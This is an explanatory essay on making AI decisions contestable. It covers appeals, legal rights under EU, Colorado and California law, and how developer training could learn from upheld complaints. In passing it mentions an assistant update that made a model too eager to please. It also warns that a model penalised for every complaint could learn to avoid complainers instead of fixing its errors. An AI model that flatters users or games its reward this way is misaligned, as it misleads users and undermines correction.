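# How contestability can correct unsafe AI: from a user's objection to a changed rule and a changed model

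## What contestability is and how an objection can reach the model

An AI system is contestable if people can challenge what it did and change something by doing so. This depends on the institutions around the system as well as the system itself. Contestability matters most where AI systems make decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit, whose job application goes forward, who gets credit, and whose post a platform removes. It also matters for general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, which mostly answer questions rather than make decisions, and whose behaviour a company shapes by training. Much of the research dates from after the European Union enacted its General Data Protection Regulation, a privacy law that gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions.

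People usually challenge a decision by appealing, and appeals procedures mostly take decisions one at a time. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022), a review of the research literature, lists this among the limits of current procedures. The limit matters more for a model than for a clerk, because a clerk who misreads a file has usually made one or a few mistakes, while a model that has learned to misread a kind of file will tend to misread every file of that kind for as long as it stays in use. An appeal can then correct one person's decision while the system keeps making the same error about everyone else with that kind of file, including people who never appeal.

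In an invented example, a benefits agency uses a vendor's language model to decide claims, and the model refuses 10,000 claims a month. Of these refusals, 800 are wrong because the claimants were entitled to the money. People with irregular income, such as freelancers and seasonal workers, receive 1,200 of the refusals, and 700 of those are wrong. The other 100 wrong refusals are among the remaining 8,800. At the start, nobody knows how many refusals are wrong or who is most affected, because the agency sees only the total and each claimant sees only their own letter.

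### Contestation, feedback and recourse

*Contestation* is an explicit demand, addressed to an identifiable body, to justify, correct or withdraw an AI decision, output or system. A freelancer contests a benefits agency's decision when she writes that it was wrong to refuse her claim and asks for a reversal. Alfrink and colleagues, drawing on work by Claudio Sarra, add that a person contesting a decision has to engage with its substance and give arguments, not just voice an opinion. The freelancer therefore needs to know what the decision was based on.

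*Contestability* is a property of the system and its institutions. The freelancer can send her letter to any agency, but the agency's system is contestable only if the letter reaches someone with the authority to reverse the refusal.

*User feedback* is any signal from users about an output, such as a thumbs-down under a ChatGPT answer or a follow-up message correcting it. Feedback need not demand anything, and nobody owes the user a reply. This is roughly why *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 43 real cases, distinguishes it from contestation.

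*Recourse* is what a person can change about herself to get a better decision next time. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give the example of a rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have got her an interview. They argue that recourse concerns a future decision, while contestability concerns a past one. An applicant who asks for recourse assumes the model judged her properly, while one who contests the decision suspects that something went wrong. The company may have its own reasons, such as liability or loss of trust, not to help her find out. Confusing recourse with contestability does harm. Advising the freelancer to find a salaried job might be good recourse, but it would leave her to make up for the agency's error.

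Huang and Grote define contestability more narrowly than most, as giving a person information that provides a basis for demanding the revocation of a decision. They use "revocation" to include a review, a correction or a rerun. They use a separate term, justification, for the questions of whether an institution should use the model at all and whether the model is reliable across the whole population. Developers and institutions, rather than the individual, bear the burden of proof on those questions.

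That separation helps in deciding what kind of explanation to give to whom, but it helps less with repeated errors. Seven hundred wrong refusals of one kind are individual grievances and also evidence about whether the model is reliable, so someone has to pass them from the inquiry into individual grievances to the inquiry into reliability. The wider definition of Alfrink and colleagues allows for this, because under it a contestable system stays open to human intervention throughout its life, from design to daily use.

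### Correcting a case and correcting a system

*Case correction* reverses or repairs one decision or output, as when the agency pays the freelancer. *System correction* changes the data, rules, instructions or model so that the same error stops for everyone, as when the agency and the vendor work out why irregular income causes the model to make mistakes and fix the cause.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, asks for both, through an impartial second look with remedies that repair outcomes as well as rules. He is concerned less with error than with legitimacy in the sociological sense, meaning whether the people under a system recognise its power as rightful. He cites research in which people accepted even adverse decisions more readily when the authority explained itself in terms they could follow.

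That finding is a little worrying if the aim is correction. An appeals office could leave refused claimants feeling fairly treated without changing the number of wrong refusals. Satisfaction with the process may be worth having for its own sake, but it is poor evidence that the system has improved.

### The path from notice to check

For an objection to correct the system, and not just the case, it has to get through seven steps. Different people control them.

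| Step | What happens | Who holds the power |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The person learns that an AI system took part in the decision, and on what grounds | The deployer (the body using the model), within whatever duties the law imposes |
| Objection | The person demands a justification, correction or withdrawal | The affected person, or someone acting for her |
| Review | Someone with authority to change the outcome looks at the case again | The deployer at first; a court or regulator if the person takes it further |
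| Pattern | Someone compares complaints and looks for a shared cause | The deployer, which holds the files; a regulator, if it can demand them |
| Decision | Someone chooses what to change, if anything | The deployer for its own rules and instructions, the developer (the body that trains the model) for the model; a court or regulator may order a change |
| Change | Someone alters the rule, the data, the instructions or the model | The deployer or the developer, depending on what needs altering |
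| Check | Someone tests whether the error has stopped and whether new ones have appeared | The developer and the deployer; an outside auditor, if it has access |

The affected person has real power only when she objects, and even then she depends on a notice that the agency writes. A review should be easier to get than to win. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision, and their account of contestability requires only the former. The review is worth little unless the reviewer can change the outcome and look at more than what the model supplied, a condition that Alfrink and colleagues take from the legal literature.

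After the review, the freelancer has little further role. The agency has the files, but the vendor has the model, and she has no contract with the vendor and probably does not know its name. Regulators and courts can apply pressure at several points, but only from outside and often late. A court usually concentrates on the case in front of it, and a regulator has to suspect a fault before looking for one.

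*Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) presents a diagram of five loops through which citizens can push back on public AI. The researchers based it on interviews with civil servants in Amsterdam who work with AI, after showing them a short film about a fictional city vehicle that detects rubbish in the street. One loop is the individual appeal. Two more give citizens a direct part in building systems and in making policy. The last two feed appeals, in aggregate, back to developers and to policy-makers. The researchers write that most work on contestability deals with individual appeals or with participation early in development, and they single out the aggregate loops for future work.

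In the film, citizens object, and the city responds by collecting less data, adding human review and feeding corrections back into the model's training. The process that civil servants described in interviews was less complete. They talked about audits and monitoring, but few working examples seemed to exist. The city's fragmented organisation made it harder to respond to citizens' reports, and some objections required a policy change before changing the software would be useful. This picture is partial because the interviewees were all civil servants, over half of them from research and innovation, and they knew pilot projects better than systems in daily use.

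A later paper, *Envisioning Contestability Loops* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2024), describes the aggregate loop in more detail. An archive collects contestations, and an automated process searches them for patterns. When certain conditions hold, the process alerts a human reviewer, who decides on a course of action, and a report goes to policy-makers and system developers. Eighteen practising designers tried the scheme in five workshops, sketching ways to make an Amsterdam risk model for illegal holiday rentals more contestable. They produced ten concepts in sketching sessions of 33 to 55 minutes. The workshops show that designers can work with the idea, but sketches can't show whether such an archive would find a fault like the one in the benefits example.

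### How a developer trains a model's behaviour

A language model is a very large set of numbers that a computer uses to continue a text. The developer first trains the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous quantity of writing, adjusting the numbers as it goes. This gives the model broad ability but doesn't yet make it a dependable assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next stage, which shapes the model's behaviour. The developer trains the model on example answers, written by people or by existing models, so that its own answers come to resemble them. The model then writes new answers to a prompt, and the developer gives each one a score, called a *reward signal*. Training adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely.

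Developers combine several reward signals and give each a weight. OpenAI says its signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the company's Model Spec. The Model Spec is a *behaviour specification*, a developer's written statement of how its model should behave, used in training and evaluation. Developers also commonly use *preference pairs*, each made up of two answers to the same input with the better one marked. With many such pairs, a developer can train a second model, called a reward model, to estimate which answer a person would prefer, and then use it to score answers that no person has read. The choice and weighting of signals strongly affects how the model behaves. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its model too eager to please, probably in part because of a new signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down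 clicks.

To correct the model that refused the freelancer, the vendor has to retrain it, because the model contains no line about irregular income that the vendor could delete. The vendor can add example decisions on claims like hers, pair the wrong refusal with a correct decision marked as better, adjust a reward signal, or rewrite the specification. After retraining, it has to check whether the change worked and what else changed. The agency can leave the model alone and instead change the instructions it gives the model, get better income data, or send every claim with irregular income to a caseworker. These options may well be quicker, and any of them is a system correction if it stops the error for everyone.

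### Which design measures close the loop

The 2022 review by Alfrink and colleagues is the closest thing the field has to a list of the components of contestability. They searched for papers published between 2016 and 2021, extracted what contributed to contestability, and sorted it into five system features and six developer practices. The last column of the table below shows where each element falls on the path from notice to check.

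| Element | What it involves | Place in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Feature: built-in safeguards | Developers set formal limits on the system, or run its decisions past a second, outside system and flag disagreements | Prevents some errors before anyone objects |
| Feature: interactive control | Human controllers, and sometimes affected people, correct or override a decision or add context | Review; **closes the loop** where corrections feed further learning |
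| Feature: explanations | Affected people learn how the system reached a decision and why the institution considers it a good one | Notice |
| Feature: intervention requests | Affected people, or others on their behalf, ask for human review and exchange arguments with the reviewer | Objection and review |
| Feature: tools for scrutiny | Outsiders inspect documentation and performance figures for the whole system | Pattern and check, from outside |
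| Practice: safeguards before development | Developers assess likely impacts and make contestability a condition of acceptance | Prepares the later steps |
| Practice: agonistic development | Stakeholders argue over data and modelling choices while these are still open | Objection before any decision exists |
| Practice: quality assurance during development | Developers test for bias and collect feedback over several rounds | Prevents some errors before launch |
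| Practice: quality assurance after deployment | Operators monitor outcomes and use corrections and appeals as signals about the whole process | Pattern, change and check; **closes the loop** |
| Practice: risk mitigation | Operators teach users how the system works and where it is weak | Supports notice and objection |
| Practice: third-party oversight | Regulators, civil society groups and other trusted outsiders audit the system | Adds outside pressure at any step |

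Two of the eleven, then, carry a correction from a case back into the system. Interactive control does so only if someone records the override, with the reason, and passes it on to the vendor. Otherwise, a caseworker who overrides the model and pays the freelancer corrects that case, but the vendor learns nothing from it.

Quality assurance after deployment is the more direct route because it uses appeals as information about the system. Alfrink and colleagues briefly mention that developers could in some cases connect contestations to the reward function, the rule that turns an outcome into a score during training. This idea needs more development. A model that loses reward for every complaint, justified or not, could learn to avoid the people who complain instead of the errors they complain about. Learning from *upheld complaints*, which a reviewer has found to be justified, is much safer.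 This is one reason review comes before training in the loop.

Some of the other nine elements can help people find a pattern without the deployer's cooperation. The review recommends letting people contest as a group and publishing individual appeals so that people can compare how they were treated. A freelancer who reads that five other freelancers were refused has evidence of a pattern, which her own letter could not have given her.

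The framework condenses a small set of academic papers, many of which are not based on tested interventions, and the 2022 study did not test the framework either. It assumes that a human has time to step in, which probably rules out cases such as shared control of a self-driving car. It also assumes that a person has received a decision. Someone who gets a bad answer from an assistant has no decision letter or case file, and may have no way to respond except the thumbs-down button, so a developer who wanted to apply the framework to an assistant would first have to build a way to object.

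## What the law lets people contest

If no law obliges the benefits agency to answer the freelancer's objection, the agency can ignore it. The European Union, Colorado and California have all created rights to contest automated decisions, but their laws differ on how much of a decision a machine has to make before those rights apply. Almost all of these rights deal with one person's case. Duties to repair the system are mostly found elsewhere in the same laws, and a regulator usually has to enforce them.

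### Decisions about people in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, based on the person's explicit consent, or authorised by EU or national law. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards. A public benefits agency would normally rely on such a law, so the freelancer would need to read her own country's benefits law to find out what review the agency owes her.

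The GDPR sets no deadline for her objection. The agency has one month to tell her what it has done about her request, and can take two more if the request is complex. She can also complain to the national data protection authority or go to court, and a non-profit organisation can do either on her behalf.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so if a caseworker clicks "confirm" under each refusal, the agency can argue that a human took the decision and the article doesn't apply. The EU's Court of Justice limited this argument in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). SCHUFA had calculated a score for how likely a loan applicant was to repay, and a lender had turned the applicant down. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself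 an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise only the lender would have to give the applicant an explanation, and it couldn't do so because SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The benefits agency and its vendor divide their roles in the same way, so the ruling might also bring the vendor within Article 22. That would depend on whether the vendor counts as a "controller", which decides why and how to process personal data, or only processes data on the agency's instructions.

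The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such a decision. In February 2025, the Court ruled in the case of a customer whom a mobile operator had refused a contract worth about ten euros a month (C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria). It held that meaningful information means an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a formula alone isn't enough. A company that claims trade secrecy has to show the disputed material to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to the information.

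In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR. The proposal would keep the right to contest but turn the article into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. A separate bill amending the AI Act has become law. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026), a survey from November, reports that amendment and mentions no change to Article 22. This is only weak evidence that the proposal is still pending, because the survey isn't about the GDPR.

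The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, adds two rights. Article 86 lets a person ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 also applies when a human made the decision based on the system's output. But it gives a right only to an explanation, so a freelancer who learns from it that the model misread her income needs another law to get the decision reviewed.

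Article 85 lets anyone, including an organisation with no personal stake, complain to a market surveillance authority if they have grounds to think someone has broken the Act. Market surveillance authorities are the national bodies that check whether products on sale meet EU rules. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the article doesn't require it to rule on the complaint or answer by a deadline.

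According to Legal 500, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 has delayed the main duties for these listed uses until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it depends on the same high-risk classification, so it will probably be hard to use before then.

### Removed posts and suspended accounts

The law gives people more definite rights when a platform removes their post or account than when they lose a benefit. Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, other than small ones, to run a free internal complaints system. Users have at least six months to challenge a decision to remove or hide their content, stop them earning money from it, or suspend their account, if the platform's reason was that the content was illegal or broke its terms. Someone who reported a post can also challenge a decision to leave it up. These rights apply whether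 a human or a model made the first decision, so users don't have to show that it was solely automated. The platform must reverse a decision if the complaint gives it sufficient grounds. It can't decide complaints by automated means alone and must have qualified staff supervise the process.

If the complaint fails, Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or 180 in very complex cases, and charges the user little or nothing. Its decision doesn't bind the platform, although the platform has to engage with it in good faith.

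### Colorado's right to human review

Colorado's governor signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026, replacing an earlier AI law that never took effect. The new Act applies from 1 January 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary of the Act as passed, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), lists the decisions covered: education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and public benefits. Deployers must tell people when they use an automated tool that materially influences such a decision. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe the tool's role in plain language. That person can then ask for their personal data, have factual errors in it corrected, and request a "meaningful human review".

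"Materially influences" is a much easier test to meet than "solely". Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), a law firm's note on the rules Colorado adopted in November, explains that a tool may meet it even if the person making the decision only reviews the tool's output. The rules probably cover a hiring manager who mostly interviews the candidates a tool ranked highest. Under this test, the caseworker's click would no longer exempt an agency.

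The Act may not apply to the freelancer's agency. Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the Colorado Department of Law, which drafted the rules, took the view in a cover letter of 6 October that the Act doesn't apply to state and local governments. The Department merely encourages them to comply when they provide essential services. This exclusion is odd, because the Act covers decisions about public benefits, which are mostly paid by public bodies.

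Suppose instead that a private insurer refused her. Her right to correct data does not cover predictions, scores or opinions, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC*. She can have the insurer change her income if it was recorded wrongly, but if the model draws the wrong conclusion from the right figure, only the human review can help her.

The Act grants that review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The bill as introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), requires the reviewer to have the authority and training to override the decision, to consider the relevant primary evidence, and not to default to the system's output. Duane Morris (2026), another law firm, finds the same definition of the review in the enacted text.

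The Department's first draft of the rules, in August 2026, gave more detail. According to Duane Morris, the company would have had to acknowledge a request within 10 days and complete the review within 45. The reviewer would have worked without automated help and, where feasible, would not have been the person who made the original decision or that person's subordinate. The company would also have suspended the adverse outcome during the review where possible. The draft presumed that a review was commercially reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic human need.

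Colorado adopted a revised version on 19 November. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that a company that refuses a review must justify the refusal with specific evidence, and that relevant factors include the potential harm, the cost of review and whether qualified staff are available. The article gives no deadline for completing a review, so the 45-day limit is best treated as a draft figure.

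If the cost factor is based on total cost, the company with the most wrong decisions has the best excuse for refusing reviews, because it gets the most requests. The August draft avoided this by using the marginal cost, meaning the cost of one more review. It would be worth checking that the final wording does the same.

Enforcement is the weakest part. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and a person who receives no notice or no review gets no new right to sue. Until 2030, if a cure seems possible, the attorney general must also give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. The bill as introduced waived this requirement for knowing or repeated violations. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, quotes the Department's plan to concentrate on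 "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The Chamber objects that such a statement isn't binding and wants a firm grace period. Someone waiting for a review might object instead that the plan would seem to give a merely careless company little to fear.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging the law, and on 27 April 2026 a federal court approved an agreed order that restricts enforcement. According to Legal 500, the attorney general may not investigate or prosecute violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would suspend the law while the case continues. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to make that request, so the deadline would be 17 December 2026 if the period runs from 19 November. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) points out that xAI might not file. If it does, companies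 will have to provide notices and reviews from 1 January, but nobody will be able to enforce those duties. Because the order, as Legal 500 describes it, depends on when a violation occurs, the attorney general might never be able to act on violations from those months, even if Colorado wins.

### California's choice between opting out and appealing

California's regulations on automated decisions are part of the state's privacy law, and businesses already using automated tools for such decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The regulations cover significant decisions in employment, housing, education, financial services and health care, but not public benefits. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $28 million.

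The main right is to be told, before the decision, that a business plans to use an automated tool, and to opt out in favour of some other process. The business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal afterwards to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. An opt-out helps people who already suspect that the tool will misjudge them, but most people have no idea whether it will until they see the result, when an appeal can still help them. Appeals are probably also better for correcting the system, because a successful appeal produces a record of an error, whereas an opt-out leaves no record of what the model would have decided.

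The threshold is close to the European one. A tool falls under the regulations only if the business uses its output without human involvement. Human involvement means that a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A business that employs such people doesn't have to offer the opt-out or the appeal. This exemption is sensible if those people catch errors, but only evidence can show whether they do.

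California also has a new law for workers, the No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. Its duties begin on 1 July 2027. According to National Law Review (2026), an employer may not discipline or dismiss someone solely on the output of an automated system. If the employer relies mainly on that output, it must tell the worker that it did so, describe the data if she asks, and have a human corroborate the decision. The human may use the same data as the system or other relevant material, such as personnel files. Using the same data gives little protection when those data are wrong. The employer runs this check, and the worker can't start it and has no guaranteed say in it.

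National Law Review also criticises the law's enforcement. Workers depend mainly on the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. Workers can sue on the state's behalf for civil penalties of $500 per violation, but they can't recover lost wages or damages for distress. This gives a worker who has lost her job because of a faulty score little reason to hire a lawyer.

### When the complaint is about a chatbot's answer

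Bad advice from an assistant is not a decision, so most of these rights don't apply to someone who receives it. Colorado's bill as introduced expressly excluded general-purpose chatbots if nobody marketed, configured or intended them for consequential decisions and a usage policy prohibited using their output for them. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, still discussed the exclusion after the Act passed, which suggests that it survived. CCIA worries that customers may use a general chatbot for such decisions anyway and so make its developer subject to the law.

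People in Europe can contest a little more. If an answer contains false personal data about someone, she can ask the developer to rectify or erase it under the GDPR, and complain to a data protection authority if the developer doesn't. She could do this if an assistant invented a criminal record for her, but not if it told her the wrong dose of a medicine, because the dose is not data about her. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, she could complain that a chatbot had failed to disclose that it was an AI, but the Act has no general rule that an assistant's answers must be correct. Under Article 89, companies that build products on someone else's general-purpose model can also complain about its developer, so the agency's vendor might be able to complain when the freelancer can't.

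Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, is the closest thing to a complaints law for chatbots. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* lists its main duties. Operators must disclose that users are talking to an AI, protect minors from sexual content and simulated emotional dependence, and have protocols for users at risk of suicide or self-harm. They must also report to the attorney general every year, including on how well their safeguards work.

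The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) defines a "complaint" as a report to the operator that a chatbot's content or conduct breaks either the Act or the operator's own published policies. If a company's behaviour specification counts as a published policy, a user could complain that the model had departed from a standard the company wrote itself. But the definition alone doesn't give users a remedy, and an answer that is simply wrong may not break any policy. For wrong answers, users mostly have to rely on the general law on defamation, consumer protection and defective products.

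### Whether an upheld objection obliges anyone to change the system

Under the rights described so far, a successful objection does not by itself oblige the deployer to look for other people with the same problem. If the agency reverses its refusal of the freelancer's claim, it has done what she asked, and the other 699 claimants with irregular income still have to object themselves.

Colorado's notice duty requires developers to tell deployers about material updates, meaning changes likely to affect the tool's output or performance. This is useful because an agency that hears of an update knows that it should test the tool again. But the information goes from the developer to the deployer, and only after the developer has decided to change something. The bill as introduced does not require deployers to tell developers that reviewers keep overturning the model's decisions.

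Other parts of the Colorado scheme come closer. In the August draft, developers' instructions "should" include methods for monitoring the tool, with analysis of aggregate data where appropriate. A company would break the disclosure rule if it couldn't accurately explain the main reasons for an adverse outcome, so it might switch to a different model before anyone objects. The draft also had reviewers record whether they overrode the tool, and why. The bill as introduced would divide fault between developer and deployer in discrimination cases and void contracts that shift either one's liability to the other. That would give the vendor a financial reason to care about errors in the agency's decisions, at least when they harm a group that discrimination law protects, which usually doesn't include freelancers as such.

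The best counterexample is the AI Act, which creates a legal route from the agency's files to the vendor's model, separate from its duties to report serious incidents. Once the high-risk duties apply, deployers will have to monitor the system and, where relevant, inform the developer. The developer will have to collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life. If it has reason to think that the system falls short of the Act's requirements, which include an appropriate level of accuracy, it must correct, disable or withdraw the system and tell deployers. Market surveillance authorities can order the same steps. The wrong refusals of people with irregular income would surely call for an explanation from the vendor. But the duty to act depends on a failure to meet the Act's requirements. An upheld complaint is only evidence of such a failure, and someone has to add the complaints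 up.

Data protection authorities have comparable powers under the GDPR. They can order an organisation to bring its data processing into line with the law, or ban the processing. They sometimes act on accumulated complaints, and one fine in 2026 followed 171 complaints. The Digital Services Act relies more on public reporting. Platforms must publish how many decisions they reversed after complaints and an estimate of their automated tools' error rate. The largest platforms must also assess systemic risks and take measures against them, such as adapting their algorithms. In California, SB 947 lets workers ask a court for an order against their employer, which might apply to a whole practice.

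So the rights these laws give individuals secure case correction but seldom system correction, though the laws as a whole secure system correction more often. Even case correction is uncertain in Colorado, where it may be some time before anyone can enforce the review.

| Law | Who may object | To what | Time | Review owed | Must the system change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The person concerned | A significant decision made solely by automated means, including a score on which a lender draws strongly | No limit on objecting; one month to respond, or up to three | Human intervention, or the safeguards in the law that authorises the decision | Not because of the objection; an authority can order it |
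| AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone | A suspected breach of the Act | None set | None owed to the complainant | Only if the developer's own duties apply or an authority orders it |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | A significant decision based on a high-risk system's output; main high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 | None set | None; an explanation only | No |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Users, and people who reported content | Removal, restriction or suspension, or a refusal to act on a report | At least six months to complain | Internal review that is not solely automated | No; platforms publish reversal figures |
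| Digital Services Act, Article 21 | The same people | The same decisions | The body normally decides within 90 days | Independent but not binding | No |
| Colorado SB 26-189, from 1 January 2027 | Consumers, including workers and job applicants | An adverse outcome that an automated tool materially influenced | Disclosure within 30 days; review within 45 days in the August draft | Human review, to the extent commercially reasonable | No; developers must give notice of material updates |
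| California regulations, from 1 January 2027 | Consumers dealing with a covered business | A significant decision without human involvement | Opt-out before the decision, or appeal after it | Human appeal, if the business offers one instead of the opt-out | No |
| California SB 947, from 1 July 2027 | Employees, except gig workers | Discipline or dismissal based mainly on an automated output | None reported | Human corroboration by the employer; no appeal | No, unless a court orders it |

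## What a person needs in order to object

A right to object doesn't help the freelancer much if she doesn't know that a model refused her claim, can't tell what was wrong with the refusal, or has nowhere to send an objection.

Whether she knows that a model read her file depends almost entirely on the agency. If the agency's letter says only that her claim doesn't meet the income conditions, she will probably assume that a caseworker read the file and explain her circumstances as she would to a person. If she knows that a model read it, she can also ask which figures the agency gave the model and whether other freelancers got the same letter. Some laws require notice that a model was used. People who use an assistant usually know that it is an AI, but they may not know what it did. An *AI agent*, a model that takes actions such as running commands or sending emails, can take hundreds of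 steps that nobody reads.

### When a decision is open to challenge

Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to make machine decisions understandable, have long claimed that it helps people fight bad decisions. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that it has mostly served recourse, for example by telling rejected borrowers what to change about themselves to get a loan. They attribute the neglect of contestability mainly to the lack of a formal definition that researchers could work with, and partly to incentives, since decision makers gain little by providing evidence against themselves.

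Their own definitions start from something the decision maker wants to know but can't observe, such as whether a borrower will repay. This is *y*, which is 1 if she will and 0 if she won't. The lender uses some facts about her to estimate the probability that *y* is 1, and approves the loan if the estimate is above a threshold *t*. The threshold reflects how much risk of error the lender accepts. In slightly simplified notation, there are then three decisions that can differ from one another.

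| Decision | Approve if | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | *m*(*x′*) > *t* | The model's estimate *m*, from the facts on file *x′*, is above the threshold |
| Epistemically correct | *p*(*x*) > *t* | The true probability *p*, given the true facts *x*, is above the threshold |
| Normatively correct | *y* = 1 | She really would repay |

A decision is *epistemically contestable* if it differs from the epistemically correct one, and *normatively contestable* if it differs from the normatively correct one, where "normative" refers to the decision maker's own aims. A bank that wants to lend to people who repay fails by its own standard when it rejects someone who would have repaid. Sometimes nobody could have shown this at the time, as when all the evidence counts against an applicant who later wins the lottery and could have repaid.

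Benefits fit the scheme better than loans in one respect. The freelancer's entitlement to the money depends on the law and present facts, so with the right documents she can often show directly that *y* is 1.

There are also two weaker levels. A decision is "somewhere contestable" if the model decides wrongly for some case close to hers, and a model is "somewhere inaccurate" if its estimate is off for some such case. Neither means that the decision in her own case was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues show, with proofs and counterexamples, that three popular explanation methods can establish at most these two levels, even when people's intuitions about what is reasonable are correct. Counterfactual explanations describe a similar case that would have had a different outcome. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around the case to show which way each fact pushed the estimate.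 Anchors looks for a set of facts that nearly always keeps the model's decision the same in nearby cases.

In one example, a model trained on a public set of 1,000 German credit applications rejected an applicant who asked for 1,344, but would have approved him if he had asked for 38 more. Asking for more money hardly makes anyone a safer borrower, so the result looks absurd. If two such similar requests deserve the same answer, the model is wrong about one of them, but the comparison doesn't show which. It may have been right to reject 1,344 and wrong to approve 1,382. The example doesn't show how often this happens, because the model was deliberately a poor one. It was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than if it had approved everyone.

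A wrong fact on file is much better evidence. Suppose the agency recorded the freelancer's best month as her normal income. If she proves her true income and the model would have approved her on that figure, the agency can defend its refusal only by doubting its own model. To find this out, she needs to see her record and run the model on corrected figures, which Freiesleben and colleagues call "what-if" access.

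*Overruling evidence* is a fact that the model never considered and would have changed the decision. For example, a student whose essay is flagged by a cheating detector might bring in her drafts and the essay's version history. A theorem supports letting her do so. It shows that giving a model more information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, if the model makes the best possible use of its information. In practice, the school has no model that takes drafts into account, so the student has to argue why they matter and negotiate with the school.

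The last kind of evidence, *predictive multiplicity*, is disagreement between equally good models. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from. Suppose the vendor trains 100 models by the same process and to the same standard, and 40 would pay the freelancer while 60 would refuse. Only one of these decisions can be correct, so at least 40 of the models are wrong about her. Unless the agency has a reason to think its own model is better than the rest, there is at least a 40% chance that it is wrong too. In general, if the facts on file are right, the minimum chance of error is the smaller of the two shares.

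Multiplicity might do little for the freelancer, though. If caseworkers wrongly refused freelancers in the past and the vendor trained on those decisions, all 100 models could learn the same mistake and refuse her. The minimum would then be zero. Her refusal could still be wrong, but the agency could easily present the zero as proof that the decision was sound. Multiplicity helps expose arbitrary decisions, and the 700 wrong refusals in the running example probably aren't arbitrary.

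### What a counterfactual explanation exposes and hides

Huang and Grote are also pessimistic about counterfactual explanations, and one of their cases shows why. Aisha applies for a mortgage, and the bank's system rejects her because its outdated data wrongly show that her debts are too high relative to her income. Suppose the bank tells her that she would have been approved if her debt-to-income ratio had been below 40%. She can work out that it already is, so she can spot the error. But it may also be true that a larger deposit would have got her the mortgage. If the bank tells her that instead, she will start saving and won't discover the error.

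The bank can't reliably pick the explanation that would reveal the error, because it doesn't know where the error is. Showing Aisha her record and asking whether it is correct would be cheaper and more reliable.

Counterfactuals work better when a person suspects discrimination. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" can be enough by itself to justify an objection. But someone has to test for it, and testing one attribute at a time isn't enough. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but select her for an interview if both were. With ten such attributes and one alternative for each, there are 1,023 combinations to test. The company also has a motive to disclose only the harmless explanations.

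Some errors are visible only to people who know the subject. In another case, a model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue. The explanation is that it would not have predicted this if he weren't vegan. This is reasonable on average, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. However, Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The explanation exposes the error only to someone who knows how both the diet and the disorder affect iron levels. Similarly, if the agency tells the freelancer that a steady income would have got her the benefit, this helps her only if she knows that the rules allow for irregular incomes.

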